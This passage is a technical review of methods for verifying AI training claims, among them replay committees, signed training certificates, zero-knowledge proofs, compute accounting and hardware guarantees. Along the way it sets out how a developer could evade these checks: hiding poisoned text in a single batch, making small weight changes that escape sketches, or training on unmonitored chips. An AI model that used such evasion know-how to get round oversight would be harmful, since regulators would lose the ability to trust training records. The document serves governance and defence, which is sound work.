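1. The customer publishes the starting model, data, order and settings. Someone runs a short stretch of honest training on different kinds of chip and measures how much the results vary. The researchers used ten kinds, from Nvidia and AMD.
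2. The provider trains the model, saves a checkpoint every s steps and publishes a commitment to all of them on a blockchain.
3. A random draw selects some of the intervals between checkpoints.
4. Each member of a committee repeats the selected intervals and compares the results with the provider's checkpoints. The provider passes if a majority accepts every interval.

The committee compares gradients instead of weights. A gradient shows, for each weight, how a small change to that weight would affect the error. Su and colleagues argue that some parts of the update rule can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. They also compare the whole spread of differences, because an average could hide a large change to a few weights.

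With limits set from the first 100 steps, the test wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps on four kinds of model. The researchers then tripled the limits and tried four forms of cheating: skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing old updates, calculating with less precision than declared, and slightly altering the inputs. The test detected every case in the intervals it checked.

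They also imitated a provider that knows OVIG's limits and stays just inside them while pushing the model towards chosen wrong answers. Without a check, this changed 86 of 100 targeted answers from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Under OVIG's limits it changed none, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. A proof-of-learning test that measured only the distance between weights also stopped every attempt when it checked single steps, but none when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart.

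These results apply only to the intervals that the committee checks. In the researchers' example, a run of a million steps is divided into 500 intervals of 2,000 steps and the committee checks 25, so a provider that cheated in one interval would have a 5% chance of being caught. OVIG relies on a deposit, which the provider loses if it fails a check, to make cheating unprofitable on average. By their formula, if the chance of detection is 5% and honest providers fail 0.5% of the time, the deposit has to be roughly 21 times the provider's gain from undetected cheating, minus its fee. That may be affordable for a small fine-tuning job. But a developer hiding a banned training method in a commercial model could gain billions, and no plausible deposit would be large enough to deter it.

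OVIG requires modest extra computing and storage. In one example, checking 5% of the intervals added 14.3% to the computing needed, and the checkpoints took up 46 gigabytes. But that example trained only 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimiser's internal state and warn that the limits may not hold after large changes to the model, training method or hardware.

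### Training Witnesses

With 300 replays, a verifier has little chance of finding ten false updates in a million. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) makes far more replays practical by running them on the developer's own machine during training. The machine repeats about 1% of the updates, or 10,000 in a run of a million, and produces a signed certificate. The verifier checks the certificate without repeating any training.

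For each update, the system does the following:

1. It records short summaries of the weights and the optimiser's state, along with hashes of the batch.
2. The developer's program carries out the update, and the system summarises the new weights and state.
3. The system calculates a random number from the records so far. If the number falls in the lowest 1% of its range, the system repeats the update with the declared program and compares the results.
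4. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, and replaces the signing key.

The random number depends on the finished update, so the developer can't know beforehand which updates the system will repeat. Each record contains the previous record's hash, so changing an old record would create a mismatch. The developer can't sign a replacement either, because the system has discarded the old key. The system also checks that each update starts from the weights and state that the previous update produced, so the developer can't insert an undeclared phase between two records.

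### Sketching the weights

Copying and hashing all the weights after every update would be too slow, so the system records a "sketch", a much smaller set of numbers calculated from the weights. Suppose a row of a weight table contains only two weights, a and b, and its sketch is

0.6a + 0.8b

Changing either weight alone changes the sketch. To keep it the same, a cheater has to change both, for example by raising a by 4 and lowering b by 3. In general, if the system records l such sums for each row, a cheater has to change at least l + 1 weights in each row they alter to keep the sketch the same.

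When the system repeats an update, it compares the sketches, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. The single weight is there to catch changes that the sketch misses. If a false update leaves the sketch and optimiser state unchanged, the chance of catching it is about

p × (number of altered weights ÷ total number of weights)

where p is the share of updates the system repeats. An update that altered nearly all the weights would have a chance close to 1%. One that altered only a thousand weights in a model with 2 billion would have a chance of five in a billion. The mathematical guarantee is therefore weak for small, carefully designed changes.

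Liu and Sharma tested whether such changes would be useful to a cheater. They took a finished model with 100 million parameters and used an optimiser to look for weights that would change its answers to selected text while keeping the sketch the same. At ordinary floating-point precision, the sketch detected all the altered models they report. This is encouraging, but they tested particular attacks on a small model, and proof-of-learning also looked secure against the attacks its developers considered.

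### Which data did the developer use?

The certificate contains a hash of every sequence of L consecutive tokens in the training data, where L is fixed. To find out whether a developer trained on a test question, a verifier calculates the question's hashes and looks for them in the certificate. If they are missing, and the certificate is genuine, that exact text was not in the recorded batches. The verifier can also check whether the developer used the data it says it used.

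This is unusual because most methods can only find evidence that a developer used something. It suits a narrow negative claim, such as the earlier one about sharing 50 consecutive words with a listed document, but it wouldn't find a paraphrase or translation. The hashes also reveal something about secret data, since anyone with the certificate can test guesses about what the data contains.

The same records could help check a claim that there was no reinforcement learning phase. The certificate identifies the program that made the updates, so a regulator that could read the program would see whether it used rewards. But a developer could have the model write many answers, keep the highest-scoring ones and train on them with an ordinary prediction program. This would count as reinforcement learning under the definition used earlier, because the updates depended on scores for text the model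 had generated. The certificate would list the tokens accurately but wouldn't show where they came from.

### Cost and detection

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest model on two Nvidia H100 chips took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as it would have without the system. At that rate, a 90-day run would take about 107 days. The largest companies train on thousands of chips, and the researchers have not shown that the overhead would be similar at that scale.

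They tested the system by secretly adding, removing or replacing training text. It almost always detected changes that were large enough to influence the model, judging by published research on data poisoning. They had spread the changes evenly over the run, which gave the system many chances to repeat an affected update. If it repeats 1% of updates, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false updates, about a 10% chance if there are ten, and only a 1% chance if there is one. A developer that could fit all its secret text into one batch would probably avoid detection. Liu and Sharma cite a study which found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models grow, so a small amount of text could influence even a large model.

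### What the certificate asks a verifier to trust

The certificate is only as reliable as the program that signs it, which runs on a computer the developer controls. Liu and Sharma obfuscate this program, the attestor, by scrambling its code so that the developer can't easily find the signing keys or change what it does. They assume that the developer can't forge, copy or modify the attestor without invalidating the certificate. If that assumption is false, a developer could sign records of training that never happened, and the verifier would have no replay of its own to check them against.

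Liu and Sharma gave a copy of the software to an AI agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a false certificate. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They say this was not a professional security audit and don't claim that the obfuscation is completely secure. A large company would have much more time, skilled staff and a strong financial motive. The system could in principle use a cryptographic proof that the attestor ran correctly instead, but they chose obfuscation because it is faster.

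The verifier also has to know the complete starting state, meaning the initial weights and the optimiser's settings. Otherwise, a developer could train on forbidden data first and present the result as its starting point. For a model trained from scratch, the starting state reveals little beyond the model's dimensions, since the initial weights are random. But a developer that wanted a certificate for fine-tuning alone would have to hand over its base model, which may be its most valuable secret.

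Finally, the verifier must count every run. A run with 300 false updates has about a 5% chance of passing, so a developer that could hide failed runs would need about 20 runs on average to get one that passes. Liu and Sharma therefore have the verifier register each run in advance and treat an abandoned run as a failure.

### What replay requires the verifier to see

| Method | Who repeats the steps | What the verifier receives |
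|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The verifier | The logged checkpoints and settings, and the data for the chosen steps |
| Neutral cluster | Computers that both sides have inspected | A pass or fail result |
| OVIG | A committee | The starting model and the whole dataset, with checkpoints for the chosen intervals |
| Training Witnesses | The developer's own machine | A signed certificate, the starting state and the final weights |

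Replaying even one update requires all the model's weights at that moment, the optimiser's state, the batch and the program. A checkpoint from late in training may be almost as valuable as the finished model. A regulator that collected such checkpoints would attract thieves, and developers would have a good reason to withhold them.

The amount of data a replay reveals depends on how often the developer used each example. If a language model is trained on each text once, replaying 0.03% of the updates reveals 0.03% of the data. Jia and colleagues tested networks trained for 200 passes through the same data, with 390 updates per pass and a different order each time. A verifier who replayed 12 updates in each pass would repeat 3% of the training but see 99.8% of the examples at least once.

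Su and colleagues say that OVIG provides no data privacy during an audit. Training Witnesses reveals less, but its verifier still needs the final weights to calculate their sketch and look for it in the certificate. Liu and Sharma list no claims that Training Witnesses can certify for a model available only through an API, which is how users reach most leading commercial models. A trusted execution environment on the server could calculate and sign the sketch, so the regulator would not need to hold the weights. The regulator would then depend on the chip's manufacturer as well as the attestor.

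## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replaying a training step requires someone to hold the weights and data, or to trust the machine that does. A zero-knowledge proof of training removes this requirement. The developer commits to its weights and data and proves that a stated update turns one set of weights into the next, without revealing anything else about them. Researchers have built such proofs for small models and for light fine-tuning of large ones. In June 2026, three researchers proposed a way to extend them to the largest training runs.

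### What the proof of one update contains

Suppose a network with two weights computes w2 × r(w1 × x), where r replaces negative numbers with 0. Its developer wants the answer 1 for the input x = 1. The weights start at w1 = 2 and w2 = 1, so the network answers 2. One update involves ten small calculations:

| Part | Calculations | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | h = w1·x, g = r(h), y = w2·g, e = y − 1 | h = 2, g = 2, y = 2, e = 1 |
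| Backward pass | a = e·g, b = e·w2, c = b if h is positive and 0 otherwise, d = c·x | a = 2, b = 1, c = 1, d = 1 |
| Optimiser step | new w1 = w1 − 0.1·d, new w2 = w2 − 0.1·a | w1 = 1.9, w2 = 0.8 |

The backward pass computes how fast the error, half of e squared, rises as each weight increases. The results are d for w1 and a for w2. The optimiser step then subtracts a tenth of each result from the corresponding weight. The network now outputs 1.9 × 0.8 = 1.52, which is closer to 1.

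A proof that the network answered 2 covers only the first three calculations, whereas a proof of the update covers all ten. Real training adds more calculations. For example, Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, and its update rule includes a square root and a division. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proofs of training are much larger than proofs of inference because of gradients, the optimiser's state and random sampling.

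To prove a whole run, the developer commits to the weights and the optimiser's state after every update, and each proof starts from the commitment where the previous one ended. The developer can also combine the proofs by proving that it holds valid proofs for all the earlier updates. The verifier then checks one short proof instead of one for every update.

A complete chain of proofs is much stronger evidence than replaying random training steps, because a chain with even one false update has a negligible chance of passing. A complete chain shows that the declared updates lead from the starting weights to the final ones, but not how the developer chose the data.

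Balan and colleagues point out that ordinary proofs of training also reveal the training procedure, because the public part of the proof encodes it. Many developers regard the procedure as a trade secret.

### The cost of proving every update

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) proved the training of logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) targets deep networks with millions of parameters. It introduces a specialized proof for the ReLU activation function and its backward pass, and combines the proofs of many layers and updates instead of handling them in order. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) proves training updates to VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

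Proofs for large language models have so far covered low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on called an adapter while the original weights stay fixed. VeriLoRA (2026) proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the adapter update for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports shorter times and folds its proofs into one certificate. However, Xia and colleagues found no model size stated for those times, so the times are hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

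| System | What it trains | Reported proving time per update | A million updates, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, about 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes | 29 years |
| VeriLoRA | An adapter for a 13-billion-parameter model | 249 seconds | 7.9 years |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | An adapter, model size not stated | 17 to 31 seconds | 6 to 12 months |

The Kaizen figure comes from Liang and colleagues and the other two from Xia and colleagues.

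A developer could shorten these times by proving many updates in parallel, because each proof needs only the batch and the recorded state before and after the update. With 1,000 chips, proving VeriLoRA's million updates would take about three days. But updates in pre-training are far larger. Xia and colleagues took 327 seconds to prove an update on 2,048 tokens. If the time grew in proportion to the number of tokens, proving an update on 4 million tokens would take one chip more than seven days, and proving a million such updates would take about 20,000 chip-years.

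Training the same model on the same 4 trillion tokens would take only about 20 chip-years at the H100 speed in the European Commission's example. The thousandfold difference is in line with the slowdown VeriLoRA reports for a single step. A proof of pre-training would take even more computation, because it would have to cover changes to all 13 billion weights instead of a small adapter.

Checking the proofs also takes time. Xia and colleagues needed 47 seconds per update for the 13-billion-parameter model, so checking a million updates without folding would take 18 months. Memory is another limit. Proving one update of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes in total, so VeriLoRA must handle one layer at a time to fit the work on an 80-gigabyte chip.

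### Spot checks on a frontier training run

One way to reduce the work is to prove only randomly chosen parts of the training. Balan and colleagues mention two systems that do this, zkMLaaS and VeriML. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to do it for frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. Their proposal covers the pre-training of dense models, and their example is Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. They chose pre-training because it still takes the largest share of training compute and because every fine-tuned model descends from it.

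The procedure would be roughly as follows:

1. The developer writes a specification of one complete training step, including the layers and their sizes, the number formats, the order of additions, the way it draws batches and the way the chips exchange data. It publishes a hash that commits it to the specification, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. The verifier commits to a random seed, which will later decide what it checks.
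3. The verifier picks random examples from the dataset. The developer carries out one update on them and proves that the update followed the specification.
4. During training, the developer hashes six tables of numbers in every layer at every update and adds the results to a public chain. A device on the network cables separately hashes the data that passes between servers.
5. The verifier signs the finished chain, so that nobody can change it, and reveals the seed.
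6. The seed selects some updates, layers and table entries. The developer reloads the weights for those updates, repeats the calculation on its own chips, and proves that the selected numbers agree with the specification and the earlier hashes.

The hashes are the tops of Merkle trees. To build a Merkle tree, a program hashes each piece of a table, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. A developer can then prove that a number belongs to a table with a billion entries by supplying about 30 hashes, without revealing the rest of the table.

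The specification stays secret because the proof uses a general-purpose machine of the kind described earlier. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the chain reveals the number of layers and the amount of storage reveals the model's approximate size.

### Why the verifier needs a network tap

The device on the cables, called a tap, provides the only record that the developer doesn't produce. Without it, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place, because the verifier couldn't check that the numbers in the developer's tables also appeared in the traffic between servers. The verifier would own and install the tap, which would only record traffic.

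Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest programmable network cards as a temporary substitute. These cards can sign what they record and would work in existing data centres, but the verifier would have to trust their software and supply chain. Neither the cards nor the tap can capture traffic between chips inside the same server. The security analysis also assumes that the tap is neither compromised nor colluding with the developer.

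The developer also has to store a lot of data. At 810 gigabytes per copy, the weights from the last 100 updates take up a manageable 81 terabytes, but those from 100,000 updates would take up 81 petabytes. If the developer keeps only recent copies, the verifier has to divide the run into short periods and finish checking each one before its weights are deleted, unless the developer can recreate them exactly from checkpoints. If the developer can't open a selected record, the verifier must treat this as a failure instead of selecting another.

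### Checking single entries in floating point

The systems in the table above prove versions of the training calculation that use whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the chips' own floating-point calculation by splitting every number into its sign, digits and exponent and checking each part. *ZKBoost* (2026), which proves the training of decision trees, uses whole numbers because proving one floating-point operation takes orders of magnitude more work.

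By the proposal's estimate, each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. One of the larger matrix multiplications in Llama 3.1 would then need about 5 × 10^13 equations, more than current proof systems can handle. The shortcut described earlier checks a product UV = T by testing whether U(Vs) = Ts for a random vector s. Here it would reject honest work, because the two sides add numbers in different orders and round differently.

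The verifier therefore checks individual entries. Each entry of T comes from one row of U and one column of V, so the proof can recompute it without the rest of the table. As with random replays, a verifier who checks k entries misses every false one with probability (1 − f)^k, where f is now the share of false entries.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend k = 4,605. The table shows what this would detect in a product with about 33.6 million entries, as in their example.

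| Share of entries that are false | Number of false entries | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 336,000 | All but 10^-20 |
| 0.1% | About 34,000 | 99% |
| 0.01% | About 3,400 | 37% |
| 0.001% | About 340 | 4.5% |

A developer could therefore falsify 3,400 entries and still be more likely than not to pass this check. Nobody knows whether so few changes would help a cheater, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the smallest exploitable deviation as an open question. Raising k to about 460,000 would restore the 10^-20 figure for a 0.01% deviation, but the proof would take about a hundred times as much work.

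The figure of 10^-20 also applies only to a product that the verifier has selected. The verifier checks a small share of the updates, so it may never check a false one. If 1% of the updates are false and the verifier samples 1,000, the probability of missing every false one is about 4 × 10^-5. If only one update in 100,000 is false, the same sample has a 1% chance of including a false one. The security appendix therefore calls the method "detection-grade". The method shares random replay's weakness against rare violations because it gives up the complete chain that makes other proofs of training so strong.

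Training in whole numbers would make the shortcut work again, since whole numbers need no rounding. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model that a developer has pre-trained entirely in 8-bit whole numbers. Xia and colleagues consider it an open question whether number formats that suit proofs are accurate enough for training.

### Limits that apply throughout the run

The developer can add promises to its first commitment, such as a maximum number of operations, and each later proof has to show that the run still keeps them. For an operation limit, the proof carries a running total:

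total after update t = total after update t − 1 + operations in update t

If the total number of operations exceeds the limit, the developer can't produce a valid proof. By the usual formula, each update of a 405-billion-parameter model on 4 million tokens takes about 9.7 × 10^18 operations. Under a limit of 10^25 operations, the developer could prove at most about a million updates.

A developer might try to understate the total, but large understatements are easier to catch than small changes to a table:

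- If the model is larger than declared, its weights don't fit the shapes in the specification, or the recorded layers don't lead to the recorded result.
- If the developer trains on twice as much data as it committed to, half of the updates use undeclared data. Seven random checks would catch this with a probability of 99%. For 10% extra data, the verifier would need 49 checks.
- If the developer carries out more updates than declared, the tap counts more exchanges between servers than the record contains.

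Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these checks would cost only $15,000 to $25,000, so an upper limit on compute is the most convincing use of the proposal.

The developer commits to the starting weights, but the basic protocol doesn't prove that they are random. A developer could therefore present an already trained model as its starting point, and every later proof would still be valid. The promised limit would cover only the recorded part of the training, and a claim of "trained from scratch" would remain unproved. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proof of where the starting weights came from to a later version. Even if the verifier chose the random seed, the developer would still have to prove that it used that seed. The tap also monitors only the cluster on which the verifier has installed it, so undeclared training in another data centre requires separate evidence.

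To support a promise of "no reinforcement learning", the proof would show that the specification contains no rewards. The developer also commits to the dataset in advance, so the model can't train on answers it writes during the run, even with an ordinary prediction program. A record of the program and the tokens would not rule this out. The dataset could still contain highly scored answers from an earlier version of the model, so the rule would have to specify whether training on those counts as reinforcement learning. If the developer applied reinforcement learning after the recorded run, the promise would be true of that run but not of the deployed model.

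To check a promise about data, such as a maximum share of documents that a public filter flags, the proof would run the filter on a random sample of the dataset. By the formula used earlier for test scores, a sample of about 6,600 documents would estimate the share to within two percentage points with 99% confidence. That would be useful for checking a limit of 5%, but not for checking a claim that the dataset contains no flagged documents.

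### Estimates without a working system

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add 2–10% to the cost of training. They contrast this with a 2025 estimate by Baker, Kulp and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs of training have a roughly 500,000-fold overhead. Most of the improvement comes from proving only part of the training computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that checking a sample of entries reduces the work for one update roughly 100,000-fold, and the verifier selects only some of the updates to check.

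The total overhead of 2–10% has not been measured, because no complete system exists. Most of it, 1.6–8.2%, comes from making training exactly repeatable. Researchers measured this part, but only on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips, where the slowdown grew from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for texts of 8,192. Hashing the tables adds an estimated 0.5–1.5% with software that nobody has yet optimised.

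A related system for fine-tuning provides some evidence. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a provider hashes its results at the boundaries between blocks of the model, so that a client can later have selected blocks recomputed in a trusted execution environment. Xia and colleagues cite an overhead of 11–36% for this system. That doesn't refute the lower estimate, because the two designs record different things, but it is a reason to wait for measurements.

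The 2–10% also depends on how many proofs the verifier asks for. The proposal's example is a run of 100,000 updates with a budget of $100 million:

| What the developer proves | Estimated cost of each | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One operation, such as a table multiplication | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, in one direction | $60 | 500 |
| Six layers in a row | $360 | 100 |
| A complete update | $14,000 | 10 |

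The total is about $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget. But this example includes only ten complete updates, whereas the error probability of 4 × 10^-5 applies when the verifier samples 1,000. Proving 1,000 complete updates would cost $14 million, more than the upper estimate of the total overhead. Proving all 100,000 would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training. These costs are based on a chip proving a million equations per second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues admit may be optimistic.

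They expect a usable proof of concept in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips. Their paper's title describes verification of frontier training as "possible", but Xia and colleagues cite the paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*, which describes its contents better. I would treat the 36 months as a target because it depends on solving several research problems at about the same time.

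### The problems that come first

The riskiest of the 13 problems in the proposal is proving the backward pass. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' longer description of the problem, nobody has proved the backward pass of a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. In another passage, they state more broadly that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a million parameters or more, which conflicts with two systems they cite. zkDL, which they describe as working for tens of millions of parameters, handles image networks, and VeriLoRA, which works for models with 13 billion, trains only an adapter. Both replace floating point with whole numbers.

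The goal is a proof for a transformer with at least a million parameters, in which every gradient matches the chip's result exactly. Such a model is tiny next to Llama 3.1, but a failure at this scale could reveal a fundamental obstacle that would require the researchers to redesign the protocol.

Attention is the main obstacle to repeatable training. In the backward pass, different parts of a chip add their contributions to the same gradients in whatever order they finish, which changes the rounding. Forcing a fixed order makes this part of the calculation 23–82% slower, with the largest slowdowns on long texts. The target is a slowdown of less than 5% for texts of at least 8,000 tokens. A similar problem arises when several chips in a server share one matrix multiplication and add up their results. The settings that made large exchanges between chips repeatable cut communication speed by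 64–89%, which the estimate of 2–10% does not include. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing special software to address this.

The tap presents a different difficulty, because it records packets and the proof is about tables of numbers. Communication software splits the tables, sends partial sums and changes the layout depending on its settings, and its makers don't guarantee a stable format. Until someone defines how each packet corresponds to a table, the verifier can't compare the tap's record with the developer's hashes. Nvidia could add a documented mode to its communication software, or researchers could maintain a modified version. Xia and colleagues know of no published design that commits to a model's tables as they cross the network.

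Faulty hardware could also cause disputes. Chips occasionally make random errors without warning, roughly 100 to 1,000 of them in a run of 10 million chip-hours by the proposal's estimate. Such an error could make an honest developer fail a check, and a dishonest developer could blame a deliberate change on a faulty chip.

Even if all these problems were solved, the protocol would not cover mixture-of-experts models such as Solar Open or Llama 4 Maverick. A dense model's specification fixes every operation in advance, but in these models a router chooses experts for each token during training. The developer would have to commit to these choices, prove that the chosen experts had the highest scores, and declare a rule for ties. Traffic between servers would also depend on the choices, making it harder to match packets to tables. However, the amount of computation needed for the proof would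 grow with the number of parameters used per token, not the total number.

Reinforcement learning is harder to cover because the model generates its own training data. The developer would have to commit to the random seeds used for sampling, so that the weights and seeds determined every answer, and then prove that the recorded answers were the ones produced this way. If a program scores the answers, as in mathematics and coding, the specification can include that program, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with this case. If another model scores them, that model needs its own verified training record. Unless the proofs are extended to reinforcement learning, the verified record of a commercial assistant would end with pre-training, and a regulator could not use it to check whether graders had access to the assistant's chain of thought.

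## Showing that nothing was left out: hardware records and inspectors

Suppose a developer proves every update in a training run, from random starting weights to a final file H. Even if the proof is perfect, the developer might have hidden other work from the regulator. The developer might have fine-tuned H the next day and given users the resulting file instead. An undeclared model, trained on forbidden books, might have written part of the training data. Or the developer might have repeated the run fifty times with different settings and proved only the version that did best on the regulator's tests.

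A verifier can close part of this gap by fixing both ends of the record. If the starting weights come from a random seed that the verifier chose, and the servers attest that they load file H, then any undeclared update before, during or after the recorded ones would change the hash. But no developer can yet produce a complete chain like this for a large model. Such a chain also wouldn't rule out the undeclared model that wrote some of the data, or support a claim about everything the developer did, such as "we have trained no other model with more than 10^25 operations". To check a claim like that, the verifier needs full accounting, which covers all the computing that took place.

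### Balancing a data centre's accounts

An accountant can look for hidden spending by comparing the money a company received with the payments on its books. A verifier can do the same with chip-hours. Suppose a developer has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and reports how it used them over 90 days:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days) | 21,600,000 |
| Pre-training the declared model | 5,100,000 |
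| Answering users | 12,400,000 |
| Experiments and smaller models | 2,700,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 1,184,000 |
| Unexplained | 216,000 |

The declared model is dense, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training it takes 9 × 10^24 operations. An H100 performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour at the speed in the European Commission's example, so the training should take about 5.1 million chip-hours.

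The developer claims the model's training took fewer than 10^25 operations and included no reinforcement learning. The accounts support the limit on operations, because the total would be about 9.8 × 10^24 even if the chips had spent all the unexplained hours training this model at their theoretical maximum speed.

The same accounts are almost useless for checking the claim about reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 operations, or about 340 chip-hours, so the unexplained 1% could hide more than 600 such runs. Reinforcement learning takes longer because the model has to generate its own answers. Even if it took ten times as long, the accounts would have to balance to within about one chip-hour in 6,000 to rule it out. The data centre's accounts would also still balance if the developer rented 32 chips elsewhere and finished the 340-chip-hour run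 there in 11 hours.

The larger entries need checking too, because some of the 12.4 million hours declared as "answering users" might have gone into training a second model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms that could help with this and rates how ready each one is for use. Cloud companies' billing records are available now and cover chip-hours, chip types, power and network traffic. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and none cover data centres that developers run themselves.

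Software can also use power use and network traffic to classify whether a job is training. In one set of tests, it was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model. At that rate, it would still misclassify 500 jobs out of 10,000, and nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who disguises training. Power meters alone are cruder, because other jobs can draw power in much the same way as training. Training the BLOOM language model drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, for example, and a climate simulation can have a similar power pattern. Ansari found no published study that measured how often power-based detection gives false alarms.

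According to Ansari, regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and none has yet set up an independent technical way to confirm those figures or find undeclared training runs.

### Sampling the chips

Shavit's 2023 proposal, in which chips occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, would help inspectors find mislabelled jobs. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips. Fingerprints from chips that were answering users should match the deployed model, and the developer would have to explain any other fingerprint with a training transcript.

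Suppose each chip in the example saves one fingerprint a day at a random moment, for a total of 900,000 in 90 days. A secret run as large as the declared one, disguised as answering users, would produce about 24% of those fingerprints. An inspector who checked 17 at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one from the secret run. The 340-hour fine-tuning run would produce only about 14 fingerprints, so an inspector who checked 300 at random would have a 0.5% chance of finding one.

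Shavit designed the system to catch large training runs, so this is not a flaw by his own standard. Sampling chips is useless if the developer has others that the inspectors don't know about, so his proposal also tracks specialised AI chips from the factory onwards, but not consumer devices. The network tap in the zero-knowledge proposal is also limited to hardware the inspectors know about.

### A guarantee processor on every chip

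Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would record much more. Each enclosure would contain an AI chip and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the chip and everything outside it, so it could read all the instructions and data going in and out. The guarantee processors on thousands of chips could combine their records into one signed statement about a whole training run.

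The records could also show that nobody has ever used a group of chips to train a model above a certain size, provided every chip in the group keeps them. Petrie and colleagues are less optimistic about proving that nobody trained a model to do badly on safety tests. They consider this plausible, but very difficult to do while keeping the training private.

To protect the records, the enclosure would erase the private key that signs the statements if someone broke in, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The processor could require a firmware update every three months or so and stop the chip from working without one. The design would be open source, and the parties would monitor the supply chain, so that each could check that nobody had built in a back door.

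Evidence from these devices would still cover only a particular set of chips. To conclude that a training run did not happen anywhere, a regulator would also need to know that no other chips could have been used for it. That may be realistic for a frontier pre-training run, which needs thousands of the newest chips, but not for fine-tuning, which needs a few dozen chips for less than a day.

### Attested training

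Ordinary servers can already produce a more limited record. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe AICert, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI risk, built with the security start-up Mithril. AICert relies on the trusted platform module (TPM), a small security component on the motherboard of most servers:

1. When the server starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware and the main system files.
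2. The system hashes the training program and data.
3. After training, it hashes the final weights.
4. The TPM signs a certificate that ties all these hashes together.

Anyone who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the certificate. The certificate alone can't show that the training used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors, because a hash only identifies the dataset. Aguirre and Millet suggest that a verifier could confirm both, but somebody would still have to search the dataset for copyrighted books, and the project had not addressed how to detect poisoned data.

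Each certificate covers one job, so a developer could fine-tune certified weights on an ordinary machine. The new weights would have a different hash and no certificate, and a verifier who checked which file the servers loaded would notice. A series of certificates could fix both ends of the record as described above, if the output hash of each job matched the input hash of the next. But the 2024 version worked only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with public data, and no outside party had audited it.

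### How long would verification chips take?

Ansari places on-chip counting of operations in the category "requires R&D", which means that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Published estimates of the remaining work differ:

| Source of the estimate | View |
|---|---|
| Aarne and colleagues, as cited by Ansari | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years for wide use |
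| Barnett and colleagues, as cited by Ansari | "Low technological readiness", with no functional prototypes |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Six to ten years for custom verification chips |
| Petrie and colleagues | Some version is feasible, but early ones may be less secure and support simpler rules |

Aarne, who also worked on the flexHEG proposal, allows five and a half to eight years in total, which overlaps with the more sceptical estimate of six to ten years. The two views differ mostly on how much a regulator could do with an early, imperfect version.

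H100 chips already have counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, and adapting them would be the cheapest option. Ansari considers it the weakest against a cheater, because the counters were designed for finding faults and firmware can access them. Another proposal spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across each chip. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. They would be hard to disable all at once, but no single enclosure would protect them. A flexHEG enclosure is easier to defend, but nobody has published how much routing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would slow the chip down.

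Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed processors where the stakes are higher. He argues that the enclosures don't have to be unbreakable as long as tampering is evident afterwards, which is the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on when it inspects nuclear sites. This standard requires inspectors to check the seals in person.

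### Letting trusted people see everything

Most of these methods exist because the verifier is not allowed to see the model. A regulator could do without nearly all the cryptography if it could send trusted examiners to read the weights, code and records and report only a verdict. Bank, tax and nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argue for such access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor who can only send the model questions may miss rare failures and can't easily find the causes of those that appear. An auditor with the weights can search for harmful inputs much more efficiently, study the model's internal values and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to the code, data, documentation and internal test results. This access matters most for claims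 about training history, because an auditor can't read that history from the weights.

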